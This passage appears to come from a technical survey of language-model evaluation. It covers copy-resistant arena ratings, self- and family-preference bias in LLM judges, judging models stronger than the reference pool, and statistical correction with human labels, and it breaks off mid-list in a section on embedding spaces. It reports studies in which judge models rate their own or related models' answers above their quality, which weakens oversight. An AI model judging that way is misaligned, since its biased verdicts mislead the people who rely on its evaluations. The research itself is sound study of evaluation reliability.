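In the original cycle, the mix is one third each of A, B and C, and every model gets a rating of 0. When the copy of B joins, the most even mix still gives a third each to A and C, and splits B's third equally between B and its copy, so each gets a sixth. A's rating is then 0.85/6 + 0.85/6 − 0.85/3 = 0, and the other models' ratings also stay at 0.

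Deviation ratings extend this protection to games with more than two players. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, suggest treating an arena as a game with three players, two that choose models and one that chooses prompts. Suppose a referee draws a choice for each player from a known distribution. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player could do better on average by ignoring the referee and always making the same choice. A model's rating is the average change in a player's payoff from always choosing that model:

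rating = average payoff when always choosing the model − average payoff when following the referee

Many distributions can qualify. The method picks one that minimizes the largest of these changes, fixes the ratings that reach this limit, and repeats for the rest. No rating can be above zero. In the two-player example, all the models are rated zero, with or without the copy.

### What these ratings give up

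Adding copies of a model no longer changes the ratings, but the choice of distinct opponents still does. Removing C leaves B as A's only distinct opponent. A beats B, so the mix consists entirely of A. A's rating stays at 0, while B's falls to −0.85.

When one model beats all the others, Nash averaging rates every model by its results against that one and ignores the rest of the data. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises a similar objection for tests made up of tasks, where a few tasks may decide the ratings even though results from many more are available.

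Small changes in the votes can also make ratings jump. Suppose A beats B 82 percent of the time, B beats C 82 percent of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C is very slightly ahead of A, the three models form a cycle and all get 0. If A is very slightly ahead, it beats both others, and B's rating drops to −1.5. A few votes between A and C could therefore decide whether B ties for first place or comes clearly last, while an ordinary average would hardly change.

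The guarantee covers only exact copies, but related models in practice differ slightly. In one test, *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) added up to 1,000 nearly identical prompts chosen to put certain models at a disadvantage. Elo ratings became increasingly skewed, while the copy-resistant ratings changed only gradually. This is encouraging, but the test did not examine near-copies of models.

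Marris and colleagues point out that ignoring repeated prompts stops people from raising a model's score by submitting many versions of a prompt it handles well. But the rating then also ignores how common a request is, even when thousands of users really do ask for help with the same kind of email. Evaluators who want common requests to count for more have to choose the weights themselves.

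## Judge models that favour their own answers and those of related models

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so evaluators often use judge models instead, which then act as the reference pool. A typical run goes from prompt to verdict like this:

1. Evaluators collect two target models' answers to the same request and remove the models' names.
2. They put the request, both answers and their instructions into one prompt. The instructions might ask which answer is more helpful and require a reply of just "A" or "B".
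3. The judge model reads the prompt and names a winner.
4. The evaluators repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If a different answer wins, they usually record a tie.
5. They turn the verdicts on many requests into a win rate or a Bradley-Terry rating.

A judge can also grade one answer at a time, either with a number or against a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria such as "contains no commas".

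A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own answers higher than their quality justifies, and family preference if it does the same for answers from related models. Self-preference is a participation effect, and family preference is a family effect.

### Why a raw win rate shows neither

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of the competing ones, while Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8 percent. These rates may largely reflect the quality of the answers rather than bias for or against a model's own work, because the eight judges together also ranked Opus's answers best and Qwen's worst.

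The same problem affects *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), in which eight models set each other programming problems and graded the answers out of 100. OpenAI's three models gave an average of 79.94 to answers from their own family and 70.94 to all others. For the two DeepSeek models, the difference was only 0.85 points and not statistically significant. Guo and colleagues accept that the OpenAI gap may partly reflect better answers. The small DeepSeek gap doesn't show that those judges were neutral either. If DeepSeek's answers were worse than average, favourable grading could have raised their scores to match the others.

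### Removing leniency and answer quality

Suppose models A and B answer the same questions, and each grades all the answers from 0 to 10.

| Judge | A's answers | B's answers | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 7.0 | 7.75 |
| B | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.75 |
| Average for the answers | 7.75 | 6.75 | 7.25 |

A is the more lenient judge by one point, and its answers score one point higher on average. If nothing else mattered, each expected score would equal the judge's average plus the answers' average minus the overall average. A would give its own answers 7.75 + 7.75 − 7.25 = 8.25, and B would give its own 6.75 + 6.75 − 7.25 = 6.25. Each judge actually gave its own answers 0.25 points more than the expected score, and the other's answers 0.25 points less than expected.

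Statisticians call this remainder an interaction. It also equals the difference between the two judges' score gaps. A scores its own answers 1.5 points above B's, and B scores A's answers 0.5 points above its own, a difference of 1.0 point. B contributes to the interaction even though it scores its own answers below A's.

However, the table can't show which judge is biased. If A is neutral, the true gap is 1.5 points and B has shrunk it. If B is neutral, the true gap is 0.5 points and A has stretched it. An unrelated third judge helps if it is unbiased. If its scores give a gap of 1.0 points, A and B have each moved the gap by 0.5 points in their own favour.

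### One answer, eight judges

Ansari and colleagues apply this idea to rankings. For every answer, they calculate:

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight judges favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 places closer to first than the other judges did (95 percent interval 1.18 to 1.26). This bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus's bias of 0.97 was almost the maximum possible for it, because the other judges already gave its answers an average rank of about 2.0 and Opus gave them about 1.04.

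The bias did not depend on the grading criteria. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without a rubric, the bias was 1.26 places. It was smaller in simulated doctor-patient consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on conversation length.

Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so the researchers don't treat it as a separate family effect. But if both published figures are simple averages of the same rankings, a judge raised its own answer by about 1.4 places and the other family member's by about 1.2, relative to judges from other families. Most of the apparent self-preference would then extend to the other model in the family.

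GPT-5.6 Terra's raw scores for its own answers were 0.75 points lower than the other judges' scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet it ranked those answers 2.22 places higher than they did. This would happen if Terra marks all answers strictly, so a comparison of scores has to correct for each judge's leniency first.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tests for this bias in image captioning. Twelve models captioned 4,500 images and scored all the captions. The researchers rescaled the scores so that every judge had the same average and spread, then did the same for the scores that each model's captions received. When the judges could see human-written captions for comparison, all 12 gave their own captions above-average scores on this scale. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest value, 3.02, where the maximum possible with 12 judges is about 3.3. Its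 score for its own captions was therefore far from the other 11 judges' scores on this scale, but the difference in points may have been small, because the rescaling magnifies small disagreements.

### Four judges from four families

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied whether judges prefer answers from their own model family. No judge saw its own answers, so self-preference could not affect the results. Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared answers from every pair of families on 194 requests, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. An answer that won in both orders got 100 percent support. If the verdict changed with the order, each answer got 50 percent.

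| Family of the answers | Support from the family's own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift in points | Judge's support for its own family minus its support for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The lift compares different judges' support for the same family's answers. It was positive for all four families and averaged 6.7 points (95 percent interval 5.3 to 8.4). The last column is a misleading measure of bias. It makes the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge look unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

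The researchers then used regression to check whether measured quality could explain the result. Without controls, the odds that a judge backed an answer were 31 percent higher if the judge and the model that wrote the answer came from the same family. With controls for the models' strength, answer length, similarity of style, type of task and other factors, the odds were 35 percent higher. Adding human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons didn't weaken the effect either. But those verdicts measure quality imprecisely, because the two people whose labels the team kept agreed on only two thirds of the items they judged.

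The judges' sensitivity to answer order probably hides part of their preference for their own family. When the team swapped the answers, 55.4 percent of verdicts changed, and those verdicts aren't evidence of a preference for either family. The average lift on the remaining comparisons was 21.1 points, but these comparisons came disproportionately from the judges least affected by order, so this figure doesn't correct for the effect of order. The average lift across all comparisons also depends on which judges are included, and it fell from 6.7 to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. The models are older ones with downloadable weights, so the numbers may not carry over to current models.

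### Answers that a program can check

If a judge scores its own family's answers higher than other judges do, its scores may be correct and theirs too low. To check, researchers need tasks with known answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two benchmarks in which a program can check every criterion. IFEval contains instructions such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests that the code must pass. Twelve models wrote answers, and each model judged whether every model's answers, including its own, met each criterion.

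The analysis uses only criteria that an answer really failed. The measure is:

ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that wrongly passes 12 of 100 failures in its own answers and 8 of 100 in unrelated models' answers has a ratio of 1.5. The table gives the ratio for the judge with the highest accuracy on IFEval and for four others. An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95 percent interval excludes 1.

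| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15* | 1.54* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78* | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08* | 1.03 | 1.10* |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30* | 0.83 | 1.12* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34* | 0.71* |

On LiveCodeBench, most of the 12 judges were clearly more lenient with their own failures. On IFEval, 11 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. So even simple, objective criteria don't guarantee neutral judging. GPT-5's ratio of 20 needs careful reading because the share it is divided by is very small. GPT-5 judged about 97 percent of the criteria correctly, so it very rarely passed other models' faulty code.

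HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from five families as the reference. By that standard, GPT-5 overestimated its own overall score by about 4 points, and the largest distortion for any model was about 10 points. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, passed its own failures less often than those of other models. But Maverick was one of the five reference judges, and the researchers note that including a judge's family in the reference makes self-preference look smaller than it is.

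Self-preference also depends on how evaluators ask for a verdict. On IFEval, it was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they scored answers separately, with or without a rubric.

### Answers of matched quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove differences in quality before the judging starts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 other models' answers to 100 requests on a scale of 0 to 10. The team treated two answers as equally good if their average grades were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answers and equally good ones from other models.

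The bias is the share of pairs in which a judge model chose its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline. The baseline is the share of pairs written by two other models in which the judge chose a designated answer in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 percent, for a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3 percent, against a baseline of 42.2 percent, for a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

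This is the strongest evidence that self-preference isn't universal, but the design has two weaknesses. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by more than 0.25 points on about half the answers, so many "equal" pairs probably weren't equal. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their results depend on these two judges, which form another reference pool.

The baseline also doesn't cancel general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. Their formula counts every pair of other models' answers in both directions, so the baseline comes to about half the share of pairs in which the judge's choice survives a change of order. It therefore corrects for sensitivity to order, but not for a judge's liking for long answers, whether the judge itself writes long answers or short ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative result could come from liking long answers but writing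 short ones, especially since the same model was lenient with its own faulty code in the study by Pombal and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy. They asked the judge to pick the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and took the majority choice as its verdict. This reduced the bias of four strongly self-favouring models by an average of 31.5 percent. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9 percent, so the average reduction for the other three was under 20 percent.

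### Recognition, familiar wording and shared mistakes

A judge model might favour its own answers for any of three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. It might recognise the answers as its own and reward them for that. It might favour wording that resembles what it would have written. Or it might repeat, when judging, a mistake it made when writing the answer.

To test whether names trigger self-preference, Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer to 200 of the questions. The average bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, so hiding them didn't help in this test. Whatever triggers the bias is evidently in the answers themselves.

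*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that labels can still affect scores. Ten models scored items described either as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model". The "your own selection" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of where the selection had actually come from. In a second test with research proposals, the same label raised the overall score by about 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

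The two studies are compatible because a judge may not know that "gpt-5.6-sol" is its own name, whereas Chae and colleagues told it directly. Evaluators have good reason to leave such labels out, but most self-preference will remain. Pombal and colleagues, like earlier researchers, also found that self-preference is related to how well a model can pick out its own text. That fits the recognition theory, but distinctive wording could cause both the preference and the recognition.

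To test whether familiar wording explains why judges favour their own family's answers, Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Judges gave the tokens in their own family's answers a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for other families' answers. When the researchers added this measure to their regression, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a 61 percent drop. They don't conclude that familiar wording causes 61 percent of the effect, because similar training could make a judge both find an answer more predictable and rate it higher. To isolate the effect of familiar wording, an experiment would have to change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

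Chae and colleagues removed the models' wording from the comparison by having each model choose 20 of 200 ready-made sentences as ingredients for a story. The judges then scored the selections. The selections still differed recognisably between models. In 50.7 percent of cases, a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made the selection. Self-preference in the raw scores varied widely, with Kimi K2.6 scoring its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others' and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scoring its own 0.90 points lower.

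These gaps alone are weak evidence of self-preference, because nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Individual judges could still be biased even when the average is near zero. Another version of the analysis, with all ten judges, found no significant average effect, but self-preference typically differed between judges by 0.41 to 0.63 points.

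Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own choices should be familiar to it. But the experiment removed the judges' own wording, because none of them had written the sentences they read. The result therefore fits equally well with the idea that self-preference comes mostly from wording.

Shared mistakes are a plausible cause of self-preference on tasks with right answers. If GPT-5 writes faulty code because it misread the problem, it may well misread the problem again as the judge and pass the code. This would produce a high ratio on LiveCodeBench even if GPT-5 didn't favour its own style. According to Chae and colleagues, a 2026 study by Roytburg and colleagues attributed almost 90 percent of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. A model that can't solve a problem is a poor judge of any solution to it, so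 a fair test compares how the model judges its own wrong answer with how it judges another model's wrong answer to the same problem.

### Similar models and shared training data

Developer names are only a rough guide to which models are related. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which found that judges favour models functionally similar to them. Functionally similar models behave alike, for instance by failing the same questions, and they can come from different companies. Similarity in writing may not have the same effect. In Awuni and colleagues' regression, the similarity of the judge's and the candidate's writing, measured with embeddings, didn't predict support.

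Training data can also connect a judge to a model it evaluates. Suppose a start-up trains a small model on answers written by a large model, then uses the large model to compare the small model with a competitor's. The small model has learned to write like the judge, so it may win more often without giving better answers. Dawei Li and colleagues named this preference leakage in 2025. Barring a judge from evaluating its developer's models wouldn't prevent this, because the start-up is a different company.

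Koyama and colleagues may have found an example of a judge favouring related models. The judge, LLaVA-1.5, favoured captions from other LLaVA models. The researchers suspect that reused components and overlapping training data are responsible, but their experiment can't separate these causes.

Hidden links of this kind also affect the studies described above. Ansari and colleagues compare a model's judgement of its own answer with seven other models' judgements of that answer. Pombal and colleagues compare how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats those of supposedly unrelated models. If some of the other models learned from the judge's outputs, or from the same data, these comparisons will underestimate the bias. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, and that there is no agreed way to measure how closely.

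### What a mixed panel can remove

The usual remedy is to average the verdicts of several judges from different families. How well this works depends on whether their biases are independent. Suppose each judge's bias towards a particular model varies with a standard deviation of 6 points, and any two judges' biases have a correlation of r. For a panel of m judges, the standard deviation of the average bias is:

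6 × √((1 + (m − 1)r) / m)

With nine judges and independent biases (r = 0), this is 2 points. If r is 0.5, it is about 4.5 points, and even an unlimited number of judges would only reduce it to 4.2. At r = 0.5, nine judges are equivalent to only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones. Awuni and colleagues cite Guneet Kohli's 2026 paper on this problem, *Nine judges, two effective votes*. Under the formula, nine judges would be equivalent to two independent ones if their biases had a correlation of about 0.44.

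Averaging several judges' rankings doesn't reduce a preference that all the judges share. In Ansari and colleagues' study, answers twice as long ranked an average of 1.31 places higher, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the order of presentation. Some longer answers may really be better. But if part of the difference comes from a shared preference for length, averaging the eight judges leaves it in the ranking, and comparing the judges with one another can't reveal it.

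Family preference is a special case, because it is tied to who sits on the panel. Suppose every judge gives its own family's answers 8 extra points:

- A panel with one judge each from families A, B, C and D gives all four families 2 extra points. Comparisons among them are fair, but a model from family E gets nothing.
- A panel with two judges from A and one each from B and C gives A 4 extra points, B and C 2, and D nothing.

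Even in a balanced panel, judges' preferences for their own model families cancel out only if they are equally strong. In Awuni and colleagues' data, including a judge from the same family in the panel of four raised average support by 2.1 points for Gemma but only about 0.9 for Llama.

Panels of judges help in most measurements. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families by majority vote on IFEval, accuracy stayed the same or rose, and self-preference fell but didn't disappear. The judges' quality contributed more to this than the variety of families. Koyama and colleagues also report that a selected and weighted combination of image-caption judges reduced bias while preserving agreement with human ratings.

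*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) used a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen judge to compare feedback written mostly by smaller models from the same three families. The judges agreed only moderately (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and Stahl and colleagues found only minor family preferences. The majority vote matched human ratings better than any other combination of judges they tried. This is a favourable case because each family had one judge.

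The choice of panel can still change many results. In Awuni and colleagues' study, when one judge on a panel came from the same family as one of the two candidates, the panel's outcome differed from the balanced panel's in 18.5 percent of comparisons. Family preference does not explain all of these changes, because judges also disagree for other reasons. Removing one family's judge from the balanced panel changed between 2.2 and 13.4 percent of outcomes.

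## Judging models that are stronger than the reference models or work differently

Even a mixed panel of judges can't correct a mistake that all its members make about a new kind of model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* looks for such mistakes. It tests whether the way a model solves easy items can still show how well it would do on harder ones after a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models solve almost all of it.

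### Predicting ability on hard items from solved easy ones

The researchers used past models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity:

1. They grouped models by half-year of release. Seven or eight models from one half-year formed the reference pool, and eight from the next were the targets.
2. They called an item saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The remaining, harder items served to measure every model's true ability with IRT.
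3. They showed a judge model two transcripts, which are full records of how two models worked on the same saturated item. Both solutions were correct, and the judge had to say which model was more capable. The judge was itself one of the three strongest reference models and saw each pair in both orders.
4. They used comparisons between reference models to work out how strongly the judge's preferences followed ability, then placed each target on the same scale.

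For one benchmark and one reference model, the last step is:

target's ability = reference model's ability + L / k

L is the log-odds that the judge prefers the target, and k is how much those log-odds rise per unit of ability among the reference models. Suppose the judge prefers the target in 60 of 80 comparisons with a reference model of ability 0.5. The study adds one to both the win and loss counts, so L is ln(61/21), or 1.07. If k is 0.8, the target's estimated ability is 0.5 + 1.07/0.8, or about 1.8. The final prediction is a weighted average of estimates like this one and the reference pool's mean ability.

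The study compared this pairwise judging with three other methods, which used text statistics (such as length and hedging), transcript embeddings, or a judge's score from 1 to 10 for each transcript alone. The baseline assigned every target the average ability of the reference pool. The table shows the mean squared error for 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026.

| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Mathematics | Science | All domains |
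|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Text statistics | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Scoring one transcript | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| Embeddings | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Baseline | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.37 |

After taking the square roots of the errors, pairwise judging was typically off by about 0.5 ability units and the baseline by about 1.2. In a test that also penalised unstable predictions, pairwise judging clearly beat the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity. Its advantage in mathematics came entirely from late 2025, when its error was 0.27 and the baseline's was 2.23. In early 2026, its error was 0.57, higher than the baseline's 0.41.

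The baseline is also easy to beat when models are improving quickly. In coding, the early-2026 targets had an average overall ability of about 1.3, compared with 0.3 for their reference pool. A baseline that added a typical half-year's progress would be a fairer comparison.

Pairwise judging had a smaller advantage over the baseline on items that every model solved. In the main analysis, weaker models could still fail an item counted as "saturated". When the analysis included only items that all 16 reference and target models solved, pairwise judging's error rose from 19 to 49 percent of the baseline's. Its error was slightly higher than the baseline's in science, but still only 19 percent of the baseline's in coding. When every model gets a short science question right, a judge may have little to compare, whereas coding transcripts can differ a lot even when every model succeeds.

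### More of the same ability, or a new way of working

Pairwise judging's error didn't grow noticeably as targets got further above the strongest reference model, while the errors of the other three methods did. Pairwise judging also beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though their reasoning was hidden. The study hid the other models' reasoning to match. However, by the study's overall estimates, no target in the two main periods was more than about 0.9 units above its strongest reference model.

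The method failed on the first wave of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. For the early-2025 targets in mathematics, the judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which came from a late-2024 reference pool that contained no reasoning models. Its estimates for the five reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, with a mean squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three other targets.

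The reasoning models were also much stronger, at 0.8 to 1.5 units above the best reference model, so the comparison mixes the effects of ability and method. But strength alone is a poor explanation for the errors, because a judge that couldn't tell how far ahead these models were should still have put them near the top of the pool. This judge's errors were larger than the models' lead, so it must have placed all five below the best reference model.

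To test whether the reasoning text caused the error, the researchers removed it and ran the judge again. The error fell from 6.20 to 3.37, which could be due to chance, and was still far above 0.24. So the reasoning text caused at most part of the error, and the judge must have underrated the final answers too.

Reasoning text helped once the reference pool contained reasoning models too. For the targets from late 2025 and early 2026, hiding the reasoning text more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. Whether such text misleads or helps a judge therefore seems to depend on the models used for calibration.

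In one published example, two models correctly answered a physics question, one briefly and the other with a full derivation. The judge preferred the derivation whichever answer came first and praised its rigour, but missed a false statement in it about the sum of two squares. If stronger reference models tend to write fuller derivations, this preference predicts ability well, and it should still do so for a somewhat stronger model of the same kind. It may fail to do so for a model whose training has changed how it writes.

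Text statistics did even worse, with a mean squared error of 578 in early-2025 mathematics. That is a typical miss of 24 units on a scale where the models were only a few units apart. The method fits a regression to features such as the length of the visible reasoning, so it was probably extrapolating far beyond the reference pool.

### Which reference models matter

The researchers also shrank the reference pool, keeping either its stronger or its weaker members. Losing the strong ones did much more damage. We'd expect this from the formula, because a judge may prefer a very strong target in every comparison with a weak model. With 80 wins out of 80, L is ln(81), or 4.4, however far ahead the target is. An opponent of similar strength wins some comparisons, which shows the target's position more precisely. Removing the comparisons in which a judge assessed its own transcripts made no difference,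 so self-preference doesn't explain the main results.

Older reference pools gave worse predictions. For early-2026 targets in science, the error was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025 and 10.39 with those from 2023. The researchers then also predicted results for targets older than the reference pool. The error averaged 0.14 for targets one half-year away from the pool and 0.59 for those two half-years away, with no clear difference between older and newer targets. Predictions therefore seem to get worse when a target is very different from the pool in ability or style, not only when it is stronger.

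Adding judges or items did not reliably reduce the error. Averaging three judges reduced the overall error for early-2025 mathematics from 3.97 to 2.75, below the baseline's 3.41, but made little difference in most other cases. Adding items sometimes increased the error, as would happen if the judge kept making the same mistake.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

A few trusted results for reasoning models could have shown how a judge would treat them, which a late-2024 reference pool couldn't. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general statistical method of the same name based on this idea. Like the AIPW correction for random samples of items, the method uses a large set of predictions to make an estimate from a small set of reliable results more precise. Its margins of error are valid however accurate or inaccurate the predictions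 are.

To estimate a target's pass rate, evaluators have a judge mark a large number of its answers, and people mark a small random sample. A later version of the method uses this formula:

estimate = H + λ(J − j)

H is the human pass rate on the small sample, j is the judge's pass rate on that same sample, and J is the judge's pass rate on the other answers. The original method sets λ (lambda) to 1, which subtracts the judge's average error from its overall pass rate. Setting λ to 0 leaves the judge out. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased.

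Suppose people and a judge both mark 200 answers, and the judge marks another 10,000 alone:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 132 | 8 |
| People fail | 24 | 36 |

Human graders pass 70 percent of the sampled answers and the judge passes 78 percent, so the judge is too lenient by 8 points. If the judge passes 80 percent of the other answers, the original method gives 70 + (80 − 78), or 72 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is about ±5.5 points, compared with ±6.4 for the human labels alone. The best λ here is about 0.65, which gives 71.3 percent with a margin of ±5.1 points. That is as precise as about 310 human labels, so the judge's 10,000 extra verdicts add as much precision as about 110 more human labels.

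An older alternative, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, uses the judge's error rates to correct its overall pass rate. In the example, the judge passes 94.3 percent of good answers, 40 percent of bad ones, and 80 percent overall, so the estimator calculates that 73.7 percent of the answers are good. But the margin of error is about ±8.6 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge, because small errors in the two rates change the estimate a lot. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the original prediction-powered method is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples.

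Evaluators can reuse a judge's measured error rates for later models only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on those models' answers. This assumption failed badly for the reasoning models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds error rates into its estimate, but offers a version in which they can differ between groups of answers. The safest course is to label a fresh random sample of each target model's answers.

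### Why a weaker judge can at best halve the labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the number of human labels a judge can save depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, adding the judge is worth at most as much as having 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many human labels. In the example above, ρ² is 0.36, so the factor is at most 1.56.

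They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the target is. The factor is then at most 2, so a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. The result rests on several assumptions:

- Every answer is simply right or wrong, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict.
- Evaluators choose the answers for human labelling at random.
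- The method must be right on average, whatever the judge's bias.
- It uses only the verdicts, without modelling which questions are likely to cause errors.

To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose a target gets 950 of 1,000 answers correct. The judge is no more accurate, so at least 50 of its verdicts are wrong. In the best case, it rejects all 50 wrong answers but also rejects 50 correct ones. The 900 answers it passes are then all correct, but each of the 100 it rejects is as likely to be correct as wrong.

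Without the judge, the variance of a single human label is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. With the judge, only the rejected tenth of the answers remains uncertain, which leaves a variance of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025. Matching the precision of a given number of human labels without the judge would therefore take 1.9 times as many. This factor approaches 2 as both the target and the judge approach perfection, but it is only 1.6 when both are right 80 percent of the time.

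A judge that passes all 1,000 answers is also right 95 percent of the time, but its verdicts are useless for identifying the bad ones. High agreement with people therefore does not guarantee a large saving or a small bias.

The saving is smaller still if the target improves on the judge without making new mistakes. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets those 80 and five more right, and model B gets those 80 and 15 more. A agrees with the judge on 95 questions because it repeats 15 of the judge's mistakes, while B repeats only five and agrees on 85. The judge therefore scores A above B, although B is more accurate. Dorner and colleagues show that when the target makes no new mistakes, using human labels to correct the judge's scores is equivalent to having at most 1.125 times as many human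 labels.

### When a judge can save more

The limit rises if the judge is more accurate than the target. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the target could in principle make each label worth up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many could make it worth up to 20. Judges can be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Many of the cheaper models that companies use in products are also weaker than the best available judges.

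In practice, the savings were usually small. On MMLU, the chat test MT-Bench and TruthfulQA, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. It was often well below 2, even for some judges stronger than the target. The models were from 2024, so these values may have changed, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above 2 for a model five points weaker, but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which is stronger. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives graded verdicts. Handling each subject separately could also help, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. But when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below 2 in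 all 57 MMLU subjects.

Later work has refined this result more than it has challenged it. Chen and colleagues confirm that prediction-powered inference with the best λ is as precise as possible for yes-or-no labels in large samples. For other kinds of scores, a more flexible correction than a single λ can be more precise. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) instead studies how to find the best few candidates in a list. It found that correcting a cheap judge was more cost-effective than using a frontier model, except for finding the last few of them. The factor-of-two limit applies to estimating a model's score, so it doesn't rule out larger savings on a task like this.

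The limit also applies to human labels that aren't the final standard. If crowdworkers stand in for experts and are right less often than the target model, their labels can at best halve the expert labelling needed, no matter how many are collected.

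## Embedding spaces used to compare models

Two models with the same score can behave very differently, so researchers also place models in an embedding space, where distance represents difference in behaviour. They use this space to find groups of similar models, or to estimate a new model's properties, such as its benchmark score or how often it writes toxic text, from those of its neighbours. Building the space requires no answer key or judge, but a model's coordinates can still depend on which other models are included.

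### From answers to coordinates

The data kernel perspective space, which Helm and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only the models' answers, so it also works for models whose internals are secret. The steps below follow the version that Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*:

1. Each of n models answers the same m queries, r times each.
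2. A text embedder turns every answer into a list of p numbers. Averaging the r lists for each query gives model i a table X_i with m rows and p columns.
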